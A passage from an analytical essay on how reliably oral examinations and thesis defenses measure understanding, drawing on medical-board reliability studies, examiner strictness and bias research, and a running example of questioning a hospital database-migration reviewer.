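Candidates whose outcome improved at the defense outnumbered those whose outcome worsened by 24 to 1. Some presumably cleared up a misunderstanding or showed that they knew more than they had written. But the defense also lets the examiners settle their differences. If one examiner wanted major corrections and the other minor ones, and the harsher recommendation was the starting point, any compromise would count as an improvement, even if the candidate had said nothing useful. The university does use the harsher recommendation in its statistics on candidates who had no oral.

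The low number of losses gives some support to premise 3, that someone who understands can show it. At most 1.4% of these candidates got a worse result because they couldn't explain what they knew, though others may have missed out on a better one.

The same number is very weak evidence about whether the defense catches people who don't understand their theses. If 2% of candidates had this problem, even a perfect defense would lower only 2% of the results. The figures also leave out anyone who would have paid a ghostwriter but was deterred by the defense. To measure how well the questioning works, researchers would need to know independently which candidates understood their work, and neither Lovat and colleagues' interviews nor the South Australian records show that.

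### A real test or a ceremony

Defenders of the viva can point to Houston's two cases, in which examiners learned things they could not have learned from the thesis. One examiner thought the viva far more important than the thesis, because a very good thesis from a poor candidate probably means the supervisor wrote much of it. Several others said it matters most when the thesis is borderline, and one of them decided about such candidates only three-quarters of the way through the viva.

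There are also good reasons to call the defense a ceremony, even in Britain. Universities now review doctoral students' progress regularly, and one academic estimated that only eight or nine of every 15 who start in their field reach the final examination. By then examiners are very reluctant to fail anyone. They told Houston that a bad thesis is partly the university's fault, that the candidate has given years to it, and that overseas students may have paid £50,000 to £60,000 in fees. A 1960 critique of American defenses made much the same point and added that failing a candidate embarrasses the supervisor, the committee and the department.

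A thesis defense is usually a real test when the thesis is borderline, but when the thesis is good, it is often a pleasant discussion among people who already know the result. Examiners can reasonably divide their effort this way as long as the quality of a thesis is a good guide to how well its author understands the work.

The hospital could put its examiners under the same pressure by accident. Suppose it announces on Monday that the patient records will move on Saturday, then questions the reviewer on Friday evening. An examiner who finds that the reviewer doesn't understand the plan may decide that the answers were good enough rather than cancel the move. The hospital should question the reviewer before anyone makes arrangements that depend on a pass.

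Doctoral examiners also tend to respond to a gap in the candidate's knowledge by asking for changes to the thesis. A candidate who has to redo a statistical analysis may learn the statistics, or may get help from a colleague who knows them. Second vivas are rare, so the examiners seldom find out whether the candidate learned the material. If the hospital sends a reviewer back to study the plan, it should question the reviewer again afterward.

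### How candidates rehearse

Candidates reread their theses, ask friends what to expect and prepare answers to likely questions. Many also have a mock viva, in which a supervisor or colleagues play the examiners. The University of Neuchâtel's *Thesis Defense* recommends rehearsing in front of both supervisors and non-specialists and trying to anticipate the jury's questions.

About a third of the people in Lantsoght's survey had had a mock defense. They rated their nervousness while waiting for the real result at an average of 3.2 out of 10, against 4.5 for people who hadn't had one. They were also more likely to consider their committee fair (91% against 76.5%). But Lantsoght found no significant link between mock defenses and results. This isn't good evidence that rehearsal has no effect, because nobody in the sample failed, only seven people had to make major corrections, and many defended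 in countries where the decision is made before the defense.

Mock vivas often fail to predict the questions in the real viva. Times Higher Education's *Push for viva ground rules* describes Hartley and Fox's survey of 29 British postgraduates, in which 90% found their mock viva helpful, but a common complaint was that it had left out important questions that came up in the real one. Tinkler and Jackson (2004), in *Viva the mock! It's more than a rehearsal*, also warn that mocks are usually very different from the real viva. This gives premise 2 some support, because if even a supervisor who knows the thesis can't foresee the important questions, a candidate working alone will probably miss them too. But some of these mocks may have been careless, and Hartley and Fox urged departments to take them more seriously.

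Other questions are easy to predict. Houston describes research by Vernon Trafford, who recorded the questions at 25 vivas and found that the more general ones were much the same in every discipline. A candidate in any field can prepare an answer to "Why did you choose this method?", and several authors have published lists of typical questions. Trafford also found that examiners asked about the content of a thesis in detail only if some part of it had dissatisfied them.

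Some universities tell candidates in advance about issues the examiners may raise. Under the University of South Australia's 2023 procedure, candidates receive the examiners' written reports, without the recommendations, before the defense. In New Zealand, the University of Canterbury's *The Information Sheet Oral Examination* says that the examiners' comments will give candidates a good idea of the issues, and advises them to discuss their responses with their supervisors. Bologna's doctors had to swear that they hadn't given candidates this kind of help. The practice is fair to candidates, who can look up a reference or rerun a calculation, but the first answer on each issue may come from the supervisor. Canterbury's examiners can still ask questions that aren't in the reports, and they will learn most about the candidate's own understanding from these and from follow-ups.

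### Theses written with AI

Examiners can no longer assume that a clear, competent thesis has a competent author, because a language model may have written it. If examiners ask detailed questions only about theses that worry them, a candidate who submits polished text they barely understand will get general questions, which are the easiest to rehearse.

So far, AI has changed what academics want from the defense more visibly than it has changed the rules. *Preserving doctoral integrity* (2025) reports that examiners in three places with different kinds of viva valued the viva as a check on quality, especially since the rise of generative AI. *When AI writes the doctoral thesis* (2026) argues that examiners should explore the candidate's reasoning instead of asking questions that merely confirm what the thesis says. It bases this on the history of oral examinations since the Middle Ages, not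 on a trial of this approach.

Australian universities planned their new orals before AI became a reason to hold them. The University of South Australia's dates from 2016. The University of Adelaide's *Oral Examinations* makes one compulsory for doctoral students who started from July 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. Since a doctorate takes three or four years, many of these students have been reaching their orals in 2025 and 2026, when AI has given examiners a new reason to want them. The two universities have since merged into Adelaide University, which also examines doctoral candidates orally.

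Suppose a thesis reports that nurses made fewer medication errors after their ward introduced barcode scanners. If an examiner asks how large the drop was, the candidate can quote the thesis. If the examiner asks whether the nurses might have just reported fewer errors, the candidate has to know how the study counted errors, but a chatbot could have suggested both this objection and a good reply. The examiner can then ask which figures in the thesis would distinguish the two explanations, and what those figures would look like if the nurses were reporting a smaller share of their errors. Examiners would need to ask such questions even when they can find nothing wrong with the thesis.

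## How consistent the verdicts are

Premise 5 is that a different examiner or different questions would lead to the same verdict. A university can't easily check this for a thesis defense, because almost nobody defends the same thesis twice. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where boards question each candidate about several patients and often have two examiners mark every answer.

Suppose the hospital's reviewer scores 6 out of 10 in an oral examination on the database plan, and the pass mark is 5. The score depends partly on how well the reviewer understands the plan, which is all the hospital wants to measure. It also depends on the examiner, since a stricter one might have given the same answers a 4. The choice of topic matters too, as it did for the medical student who happened to be asked about the kidney. Chance events, such as a bad night's sleep or a misheard question, also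 affect the score.

The choice of topic can distort verdicts in two ways. Some topics are harder for everyone, which is unfair only if candidates get different ones, as they do when the questions are unscripted. Candidates also have their own strong and weak topics, even when the topics are equally hard on average. Giving everyone the same topic doesn't remove this second effect, which is called case specificity.

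### Splitting a score into its parts

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, estimates how much different sources contribute to the variance in scores, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If two examiners watch the same session and give different marks, the candidate's ability can't explain the difference. If one candidate does well on Monday's patient and badly on Tuesday's, general ability can't explain that either. With enough scores, a statistician can divide the variance among candidates, examiners, cases and everything else.

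In *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine*, Hoffman, Swanson and colleagues (2024) studied the reliability of an examination that doctors in Australia and New Zealand must pass to become intensive-care specialists. In a "Hot Case", the candidate spends ten minutes examining a real patient, then ten minutes presenting the findings and answering questions from two examiners. Each candidate does two Hot Cases, with different examiners. The researchers used data from 592 Hot Cases from 2019 to 2022.

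| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Candidate's ability | 25% |
| Case difficulty and case specificity | 63.4% |
| Examiner's severity | 3.5% |
| Other error | 8.2% |

Candidates call the examination a "lucky dip". The college had not consistently recorded which patient was which, so the 63.4% combines the effect of patients who were hard for everyone with the effect of patients who didn't suit a particular candidate.

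Averaging over more cases makes lucky and unlucky ones partly cancel out, so the case variance is divided by the number of cases. The examiner variance and other error shrink with the number of marks. This gives a simple formula:

reliability = candidate ÷ (candidate + case ÷ number of cases + (examiner + other) ÷ number of marks)

For two cases with two examiners each, there are four marks, and the reliability is 25 ÷ (25 + 63.4/2 + 11.7/4) = 25 ÷ 59.6 = 0.42. A reliability of 0 means that the scores contain nothing but error, and 1 means that they contain none. Medical boards usually want at least 0.8 when a career depends on the result. Hoffman and colleagues projected what other arrangements would achieve:

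| Cases | One examiner per case | Two examiners per case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 11 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

So a candidate would need about 11 cases, or nearly four hours, instead of two.

Reliability is also roughly the correlation to expect between the results of two separate sittings, so it can be used to estimate how many verdicts would change. If half of the candidates pass and the scores follow a bell curve, a reliability of 0.42 means that about 64% of candidates would get the same verdict from a second sitting, compared with 50% if each verdict were decided by a coin toss. A reliability of 0.8, the usual standard, raises the figure only to about 80%. The candidates whose verdicts changed would mostly be those close to the pass mark. Hot Case candidates are often close to it, since the average score was 5.17 and the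 pass mark is 5.

### Agreement within one session

More encouragingly, Hoffman and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between the marks of two examiners who watched the same case. But candidates' scores on the two cases had a correlation of only 0.30. These figures are compatible because two examiners who watch a candidate struggle with a patient in liver failure will probably agree that it went badly, but neither has learned how the candidate would have handled a head injury.

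The 0.91 is probably too high, because the examiners marked separately but could discuss their scores and change them before recording them. Bihari, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *The CICM second part viva reliability coefficient*, object to a later analysis of the same college's viva for this reason. That analysis put the viva's reliability at 0.61 and the examiners' share of the variance at 1.4%, which Bihari and colleagues, all examiners for the college, call "not credible". Conferring brings a pair's marks together, but some pairs can still be stricter than others. In a similar British examination where examiners mark independently, severity accounted for about 12% of one part of the variance, compared with about 3.5% of the same part in the college's viva. Bihari and colleagues still agree that asking about more cases would help.

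Examiners can matter even more than that. *Pass/fail decisions and standards* analyzes 313,593 scores from a clinical examination in which candidates move between short practical tasks, called stations. Differences between examiners accounted for 15.9% of the variance in scores, and differences between candidates for 11.4%. Two-thirds of the variance remained unexplained, and much of that may be case specificity.

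Many studies of orals report only how well the marks within one session agree. *Consistency, Inter-rater Reliability, and Validity of 441 Consecutive Mock Oral Examinations* covers practice orals that 190 trainee anesthesiologists took between 1989 and 1993, in a format close to that of the American specialty board. Examiners agreed 84% of the time on whether a trainee had passed. The study reports agreement beyond chance of 0.68, which fits a pass rate of about half, since guessing would then produce 50% agreement and 84% is 68% of the way from there to perfect agreement. The component scores of an oral also correlated well, with an internal consistency of 0.82. These are good results, but they don't measure how likely a trainee who failed was to pass with other questions.

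An oral examination can have good internal consistency but poor reliability. In *Reliability of a viva assessment of clinical reasoning*, Vaughan, Orrock and Grace (2017) tested 15 osteopathy students at five ten-minute stations, each with its own patient history and its own examiner, who asked a fixed list of questions. Internal consistency was 0.88, so students who did well on some questions tended to do well on the rest. But the reliability of the whole examination was only 0.53, and reaching 0.80 would have taken 18 stations, or three hours. Average marks varied more between stations than between students. Because each examiner handled only one patient history, it is impossible to tell whether the low-scoring stations had harsh examiners or hard cases. All of these figures are rough because there were only 15 students.

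*Reliability of Oral Certification Examinations* (Suanthong, 2008) has the highest figures, listing five structured orals with reliabilities between 0.92 and 0.97. In one of them, two examiners each rated ten tasks in each of three cases, giving 60 ratings per candidate and a reliability of 0.97. But because those ratings came from only three cases, they contain much less information than 60 unrelated ratings would. Hoffman and colleagues project a reliability of 0.52 for three cases with two examiners each. The structured oral may well have been more reliable than that, but 0.97 probably overestimates how well its results would repeat with three new cases.

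A recent trial has a similar weakness. Sabqat, Ain and Khan (2026), in *Validity and Reliability of SCOPE (Structured Comprehensive Oral Problem-based Examination)*, tested a structured viva on 37 final-year medical students in Pakistan in spring 2025. The examiner picked two topics from set lists, made up a problem for each, and moved from questions about facts to questions about applying them. Reliability was 0.79 for ranking the students and 0.70 for judging them against a fixed standard. Ranking is easier because a question type that everyone finds hard lowers all the scores without changing their order. Using six problems instead of two would raise these reliabilities to 0.92 and 0.79.

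This is promising for anyone who wants examiners to write their own questions. But each student had only one examiner for both problems. A generous examiner would have raised a student's marks on both, and the analysis would have counted the increase as the student's ability. Sabqat and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure differences between examiners.

### The studies that made boards distrust orals

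The evidence that discredited orals in the 1960s and early 1970s was cruder. Davis and Karunathilake cite three critical studies from 1967 to 1971, including one of the American anesthesiology board's orals and one of students at Harvard Medical School. The Harvard researchers could not show that an oral reliably measured problem-solving or decision-making. *Oral Exams* (Bax, 2014), a set of slides for European medical examiners, also cites a 1966 study that found a poor correlation between written and interview examination results, and a 1969 study that found low agreement between examiners.

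Bax also cites a 1968 study of dental vivas in which examiners whose marks correlated well still disagreed about who should pass. This can happen because correlation only measures whether two sets of marks rise and fall together. If one examiner always gives exactly one mark less than another, their marks correlate perfectly, but they will disagree about every candidate whom the more lenient examiner only just passes.

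Written examinations were also marked inconsistently. Bax describes an exercise in which 15 experts marked the same 15 scripts and later marked them again. Their second marks often differed from their first, and they did not all draw the line between pass and fail in the same place. But a board can have someone else re-mark a script, which is impossible with an unrecorded oral.

By 1987 David Swanson had measured how using more than one examiner affects the reliability of an oral exam. According to Davis and Karunathilake, an exam with four role-playing cases had a reliability of 0.45 when the same examiner handled every case and 0.69 when each case had a different examiner. With eight cases and eight examiners, reliability was 0.82.

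These figures imply that an examiner's effect on a candidate's score varied about as much as the candidates' ability did. An examiner who takes a dislike to a candidate in the first case may still dislike them in the fourth, and adding more cases with the same examiner doesn't average that out. If the figures are comparable, eight cases with one examiner would have had a reliability of about 0.47, and adding more could not have raised it above 0.5. This examiner effect is much larger than the 3.5% in the intensive-care study, where the examiners conferred.

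### What more time buys

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an examination that is k times as long as one with reliability r:

new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If an hour-long oral has a reliability of 0.50, half the variance in scores comes from real differences between candidates and half from error. Two hours of questioning halve the error variance, so the reliability rises to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5) = 0.67. Four hours halve it again, giving 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.80. The gains keep shrinking, and reaching 0.90 would take nine hours.

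Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2005), in *Assessing professional competence*, published slightly higher figures for orals: 0.50 for one hour, 0.69 for two and 0.82 for four. The last two match Swanson's results for four and eight cases. Working the formula backward from 0.69 gives 0.53 for one hour, so the 0.50 may be a little low. These figures are a weak test of the formula, because those for longer examinations are probably projections rather than results from candidates who sat them.

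Van der Vleuten's later slides, *The assessment of Profesional Competence* (2018), give figures for orals that match the formula exactly. For four hours of multiple-choice questions, the slides and the formula both give 0.87, so the 2005 article's 0.93 looks like a misprint. The table uses the 2018 figures.

| Format | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
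| Short essays about cases | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Long written simulations of a patient | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Oral examination about cases | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Oral about a real patient the candidate has just seen | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Circuit of practical stations | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Short orals after watching the candidate with a patient | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

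Multiple-choice tests are more reliable than ordinary orals for the same testing time, presumably because they can cover dozens of unrelated topics in an hour. They would reach a reliability of 0.80 after about two and a half hours, compared with four for orals. But the gap is smaller than the boards' distrust of orals might suggest, and the long written simulations were less reliable than orals. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth warn against using such a table to rank the formats, because each format's figure comes from a single study and the studies had different designs.

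Dividing an examination into stations doesn't guarantee high reliability either. According to *Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs), psychiatry and the Clinical assessment of Skills*, most station-based examinations have reliabilities between 0.5 and 0.6. One for trainee surgeons reached above 0.8, but needed 38 stations in three hours. At about four and a half minutes per station, an examiner would have little time for follow-up questions.

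Reliability also depends on who takes the examination. Davis and Karunathilake cite Val Wass and colleagues' estimate that a single 20-minute oral for British general practitioners has a reliability of 0.7, and that four such orals with different examiners have a reliability of 0.9. A single Hot Case also takes 20 minutes, but its reliability is about 0.27. The general practitioners' oral was structured, which may explain some of the difference. The candidates probably explain some of it too, because those taking Hot Cases have already passed a written examination that removed the weakest, and similar people are harder to tell apart. With the same questions and the same errors, doubling the variance in candidates' ability would raise the reliability of two Hot Cases from 0.42 to 0.59.

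### Many short examinations instead of one long one

Researchers first noticed case specificity in written simulations of patients, where a candidate's performance on one case was a poor guide to their performance on the next, even in the same field. Van der Vleuten, Schuwirth and colleagues (2010) recall in *The assessment of professional competence* that this came as a surprise. They estimate that a minimally reliable result takes at least three or four hours of testing, and conclude that a single measure can't be relied on.

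An hour is therefore usually better spent on several short conversations about different topics, with different examiners, than on one long conversation. A board with two examiners should also consider separating them. Two Hot Cases, each with two examiners, take 80 minutes of examiners' time in total and have a reliability of 0.42. Four cases, each with one examiner, take the same time and would have a reliability of 0.57. The drawbacks are that the candidate is examined for twice as long, the college has to find twice as many patients, and there is no second examiner to act as a witness if the candidate complains.

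Daelmans, Scherpbier and colleagues (2001), in *Reliability of clinical oral examinations re-examined*, tried giving several orals, instead of the usual one, to students finishing a placement in an outpatient clinic. The staff managed a moderate increase in the number of orals and examiners, and several orals together were more reliable than one. An examiner's overall judgment was also more reliable than the average of the checklist marks.

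Unscripted follow-ups make oral exams hard to standardize, as the *AAPM WGTEACH Report 366* for teachers of medical physics notes, but people disagree about whether examiners must therefore give up choosing their own questions. Supporters of structured orals can point to the review *Structured viva validity, reliability, and acceptability as an assessment tool*, which cites an internal consistency of 0.80 for structured vivas and 0.50 for conventional ones. It also cites a study in which a structured rating procedure had a reliability of 0.7 to 0.8, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for unstructured vivas.

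Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth argue that using enough topics and examiners matters much more than standardization. Educators introduced station-based examinations to make assessment more objective, but on this view the examinations became more reliable mainly because candidates faced more cases and examiners. The evidence for structure doesn't really contradict this, because internal consistency measures only how well the marks within a session fit together, and a structured rating procedure restricts how examiners mark, not what they ask. *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam* (Torab-Miandoab, Ghafourifard and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large review, covered 102 studies and found that structured orals were more reliable than traditional ones. It doesn't settle the matter, because its figures for this are again internal consistency (a median of 0.75) and agreement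 between examiners (0.47 to 0.82).

The hospital could therefore set the marking criteria and the parts of the plan to cover in advance, and leave the follow-up questions to the examiner. In twenty minutes, two examiners could each cover two parts of the plan, spending five minutes on each, though that leaves time for only a few follow-ups per part.

The hospital's task is also narrower than a medical board's. The board uses a few patients to predict how a doctor will treat thousands of others, while the hospital uses a few parts of a plan to judge whether the reviewer understands the rest of it. A reviewer's performance may vary less between parts of a plan than a doctor's does between patients, because the parts depend on one another, but the medical studies can't show whether it does. They do suggest that a reviewer who understood last week's database plan may not understand this week's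 plan for the hospital's network.

### Consistent and wrong

In the formula for reliability, "candidate" means anything about a candidate that affects the score in every session, which includes confidence, fluency and dress as well as understanding. Davis and Karunathilake cite studies in which oral marks varied with candidates' personality scores, verbal style and dress. Bax describes a psychiatry viva with 40 medical students and six consultants in which what the students said was not the main influence on their results, and their scores were related to how confident they were. The consultants also agreed poorly with one another. If confidence had impressed them all equally, they would have agreed better without learning any more about what the students knew.

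Extra sessions don't correct the error of mistaking confidence for understanding. Suppose that half of the stable differences between candidates' scores come from understanding and half from an unrelated ability to sound confident. With a reliability of 0.80, the correlation between scores and understanding would be √(0.80 × 0.5) = 0.63. Many more sessions could raise the reliability to 0.95, but the correlation would rise only to 0.69, and it could never exceed 0.71.

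Comparing oral results with other tests gives a partial check on the verdicts. In the anesthesiology study, mock oral scores correlated at 0.47 with a written examination and 0.41 with teachers' evaluations. In the review of structured vivas, the correlation with multiple-choice tests was 0.52. So orals measure something related to knowledge, but moderate correlations are hard to interpret, because even an oral that measured understanding perfectly might disagree with a multiple-choice test that crammers can pass.

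Rehearsal can produce consistent scores too, as it did on the hospital's quiz. When van der Vleuten's medical school introduced station-based examinations, students immediately began memorizing the checklists examiners marked from. A student who had learned the checklist would do well with any examiner who followed it.

Examiners can also share a mistake. If they all believe that matching record counts prove the copying worked, they will all fail a reviewer who says a nurse could still see the wrong dose.

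## How much depends on the examiner

Premise 4, that the examiner can tell good answers from poor ones, requires the examiner to know the subject. An examiner who thinks that matching record counts prove the copying worked, for example, doesn't know enough about databases. The examiner also needs the skill to notice a weak answer, ask a follow-up that doesn't give the answer away, and judge the reply.

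General expertise isn't enough either. Like the judges in the lie-detection studies, the examiner has to know what to look for. PACES, a British clinical examination that doctors take before specializing in internal medicine, has two examiners for each patient. Both assess the patient before any candidate does, and agree on marking criteria (McManus, Elder and Dacre, 2013, *Investigating possible ethnicity and sex bias in clinical examiners*). Before the reviewer comes in, the hospital's examiner could similarly work through the plan and write down what a good answer would mention.

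### Interviewers who didn't notice random answers

Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, had 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University interview another student for twenty minutes and then predict that student's grade average for one semester. Two-thirds of the interviewers could ask only questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no. For half of these interviewers, the interviewee answered honestly for ten minutes and then, after a break, chose answers by a secret rule unrelated to the truth.

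Under the rule, the interviewee said yes if the last two words of the question began with letters from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. So "Do you study on weekends?" would get a yes, because O and W are both in the second half, while "Do you study at weekends?" would get a no.

Some interviewees worried that their answers would sound like nonsense, but the interviews went on as normal. Afterwards the interviewers rated, on a four-point scale, whether they could infer a lot about the person. Those who had heard random answers gave an average of 2.85, compared with 2.72 for honest yes-or-no answers and 2.80 for an ordinary conversation. These differences could easily be chance, but the random answers hadn't lowered the interviewers' average confidence.

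The interviews also seem to have made the predictions worse. Everyone learned the student's earlier grade average before predicting, which alone had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual result. People's predictions had a correlation of 0.31 for a student they had interviewed and 0.61 for one they hadn't met. In a second experiment, 64 people watched recorded interviews, which neither helped nor hurt their predictions. When told that half the recordings contained random answers, they accepted 29 of the 32 honest interviews but caught only 13 of the 32 random ones.

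Dana and colleagues think people can make a coherent story out of almost any set of answers. They give the example of a job applicant who had been told the wrong time and arrived 25 minutes late, believing she was early. The panel offered her the job on the spot, and one interviewer later admired how composed she had been about being late. Nobody had asked her anything that would have tested this impression. Follow-up questions can make the problem worse, because an interviewer can keep asking them until the answers fit.

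An examiner has an advantage over these interviewers, who couldn't check whether a stranger studied on weekends. If the reviewer says that a 2 a.m. prescription goes straight into the new database, an examiner who knows the plan will recognize the mistake. Vague answers such as "the log takes care of that" are more dangerous, because a friendly examiner may supply the missing explanation and give the reviewer credit for it. It helps to decide before asking a follow-up which replies would count against the reviewer.

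### Follow-ups that give the answer away

Suppose the examiner asks what step 4 of the plan is for, and the reviewer says it makes sure that everything copied correctly. This is a weak answer, because step 4 only counts records. A poor follow-up would be, "But it only counts records, so it wouldn't notice a wrong dose, would it?" The reviewer agrees and adds that somebody should also compare the contents. The reviewer now seems to have found the flaw that the examiner pointed out.

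A better follow-up would be, "What could go wrong with the copying that step 4 wouldn't catch?" A reviewer who understands the step can think of an error such as a changed dose. One who has memorized the plan may reply that a missing record would show up in the count, which is true but doesn't answer the question. If the reviewer gets stuck, the examiner can mention the changed dose, but should note that the reviewer needed the hint.

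ACER, an Australian research organization that advises medical colleges, found that many examiners are unsure how much help they may give. *Improving oral assessment implementation*, its paper on the subject, distinguishes five kinds of prompting: reading out a scripted question, repeating it, asking the candidate to be more specific, probing how well they understand, and leading them toward a different answer. ACER warns that leading questions threaten the validity of the result, and that high-stakes examinations may forbid everything beyond repeating and clarifying. Under such a ban, examiners would treat candidates more equally, but they could not ask the probing questions that premise 2 depends on.

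Examiners sometimes lead candidates. *Stakeholder perspectives on the Emirati board comprehensive clinical examination* quotes an official observer who found examiners' comments "sometimes leading", and a candidate who found it stressful that the examiner kept asking "are you sure?"

A more common problem is that examiners don't probe at all. In 1966 C. H. McGuire analyzed the questions in American specialty board oral exams. Davis and Karunathilake quote the conclusion that the exams measured the ability to "recall isolated fragments of knowledge rapidly and under stress", and that candidates rarely cited evidence for their answers.

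Half a century later, examiners at a German medical school were doing much the same. Huber-Lang, Palmer and colleagues (2017), in *Visions and reality*, classified 4,051 questions and tasks that 28 examiners at the University of Ulm set in the two-day final licensing oral. About 70% tested only factual knowledge. Fewer than 10% on the first day and 20% on the second required the candidate to solve a problem. Even at the bedside, where examiners could watch the candidate work, they spent more than 80% of the time on theoretical questions.

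The examiners also asked questions quickly. On the second day, each candidate got an average of 86 questions in 44 to 60 minutes, which left 30 to 40 seconds for each question and its answer. A candidate can name a drug in that time but can hardly explain a choice between two treatments and then defend it. The rules let these examiners ask almost anything, so they didn't have to ask for facts. They probably did so because factual questions are the easiest to think of on the spot and to mark.

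The Ulm study covers only one university, and its observers classified each question as they heard it, without a recording. Still, it suggests that examiners who are free to ask follow-up questions won't necessarily ask them.

### Strict and lenient examiners

Doctors call strict examiners hawks and lenient ones doves. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, measured this difference in PACES, using 142,030 marks that 1,259 examiners gave 10,145 candidates between 2001 and 2004. Each candidate did seven tasks, and two examiners marked each task without conferring.

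If examiner A usually marks lower than B, and B marks lower than C, then A is probably stricter than C, even if the two have never worked together. Chess rankings use similar reasoning. The statistical model is:

log-odds of reaching a mark = candidate's ability − difficulty of the task − height of the mark − examiner's strictness

Examiners' strictness had a standard deviation of 0.33, compared with 0.87 for candidates' ability on the same scale. Adjusting for strictness would have moved 2.6% of all candidates from fail to pass and 1.5% from pass to fail, so about one result in 25 depended on which examiners the candidate got.

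The effect was this small because each candidate met ten examiners, whose differences in strictness partly averaged out. When about half of the candidates pass, the share of results that would change is roughly arctan(s ÷ c) ÷ π, where s is the standard deviation of the examiners' average strictness and c is the standard deviation of the candidates' scores. With ten examiners, s is 0.33 ÷ √10 = 0.10, and the formula gives 3.8%, close to the actual 4.1%. With a single examiner, s is 0.33, and the formula gives about 11.5%, or one result in nine. A hospital that uses one examiner should expect a share closer to 11.5%.

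In *Influence of pairing in examiner leniency and stringency (‘hawk-dove effect’)*, Sciberras, Klimek and colleagues (2024) studied 325 examiners and 2,905 candidates in a European oral examination in anesthesiology, and put the examiners' share of the variance at about 26%. But they seem to have compared standard deviations (0.42 for the examiners and 1.13 for the candidates) instead of variances. Squaring these gives the examiners a share of about 12%, the same as in PACES. Strictness can matter much more. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* cites a 2008 study of a communication skills test in which examiners' strictness explained 44% of the variance in scores and students' ability explained 10%.

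Strictness is at least fairly easy to correct, because it is a lasting habit. Among PACES examiners who had seen at least 200 candidates, strictness in earlier examinations correlated at 0.60 with strictness in later ones. A board can therefore adjust the marks, or pair strict examiners with lenient ones. More of the European examiners could have been paired this way, since in 36% of their pairs both examiners were stricter than average.

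A strict examiner may still rank the candidates perfectly. But if an examiner can't tell a good explanation from a confident bad one, no adjustment to the scores will help, because some will be too high and others too low.

### Whether training helps

Training seems to make examiners stricter. Schickler, Brüstle and Biller (2015), in *The Final Oral/Practical State Examination at Freiburg Medical Faculty in 2012*, compared the grades of 315 students, some of whom had faced a panel with at least one member who had taken an examiners' workshop. Students averaged 1.99 with a trained examiner on the panel and 1.70 without one, on the German scale where 1 is the best grade. Panels with a trained member also used a wider range of grades. The difference was larger when the training was recent.

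The students averaged 2.45 on their written examination, and the trained panels' grades were a little closer to that than the untrained panels' grades. But stricter grades aren't necessarily more accurate, and Schickler and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't show whether the quality of the examination had improved. The examiners who took the workshop may also have been more conscientious to begin with.

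Ulm has run a similar one-day workshop since 2007. Oechsner, Geiler and Huber-Lang (2013), in *The impact of a dedicated training program for oral examiners*, sent a survey to all 367 people who had attended, and most of the 63 who replied thought it had helped them. But 34 of the 59 who answered one question had seen candidates pass whom they considered incompetent and perhaps even dangerous to patients. The survey can't show whether the panel or the respondent had misjudged these candidates.

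When the workshop had been running for about six years, observers at Ulm found that 70% of examiners' questions still asked for facts. This doesn't prove that the training failed, because mostly new examiners attend such courses, and nobody reported how many of the 28 examiners had attended one. The airport trial is better evidence that people can learn to question well, but its agents trained for two weeks.

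### Accent, fluency and nerves

An examiner who is used to a candidate's accent may easily follow an answer that another examiner finds muddled. Earlier studies linked marks to candidates' confidence, verbal style and dress. Davis and Karunathilake also cite an analysis of the language used in the oral exam for British general practitioners, which concluded that candidates from ethnic minorities and those who trained abroad may face hidden difficulties that lead to discrimination. Other critics suggested that working-class candidates, and sometimes women, may also be at a disadvantage.

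In the 2013 study of PACES, McManus and colleagues looked for bias in more than 2,000 examiners. They compared each examiner's marks with those of other examiners who had watched the same performances, so differences between performances couldn't explain a gap in marks. They found no examiner with a significant bias toward men or women, and only one whose marks suggested an ethnic bias.

This is reassuring about individual examiners, but the method can't detect a bias they all share. If every examiner marked a hesitant speaker down by the same amount, none of them would stand out. White candidates have a higher pass rate in PACES, but similar gaps appear in machine-marked examinations, so biased examiners can't be the whole explanation.

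Nerves are another possible source of unfairness. Davis and Karunathilake cite four works, published between 1966 and 1997, for the claim that orals can frighten candidates into performing badly. But they found no evidence that orals are more stressful than other examinations, and one doctor wrote that examining a patient in front of the examiners was worse. Even if orals are no more stressful on average, they may be much more stressful for some candidates.

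An examiner's impression of one answer can also affect how they judge the next. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review covering Germany, Austria and Switzerland, mentions the halo effect, in which one striking quality influences how others are judged, and the tendency for first impressions to dominate. An examiner can limit this a little by marking each answer before asking about the next part of the plan. Questions with short, checkable answers, such as where a prescription is at 3 a.m., also help because a confident manner makes little difference to the mark.

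### Using structure to replace skill

A board that can't find enough skilled examiners can decide more of the examination in advance.

| Format | Fixed in advance | Left to the examiner | What candidates can prepare if the questions leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | At most the general subject | Questions, follow-ups and standards | The examiner's favorite questions |
| Semi-structured | Topics, opening questions and marking criteria | Follow-ups | Their opening answers |
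| Fully scripted | All questions, follow-ups and model answers | Matching replies to the model answers | Everything |

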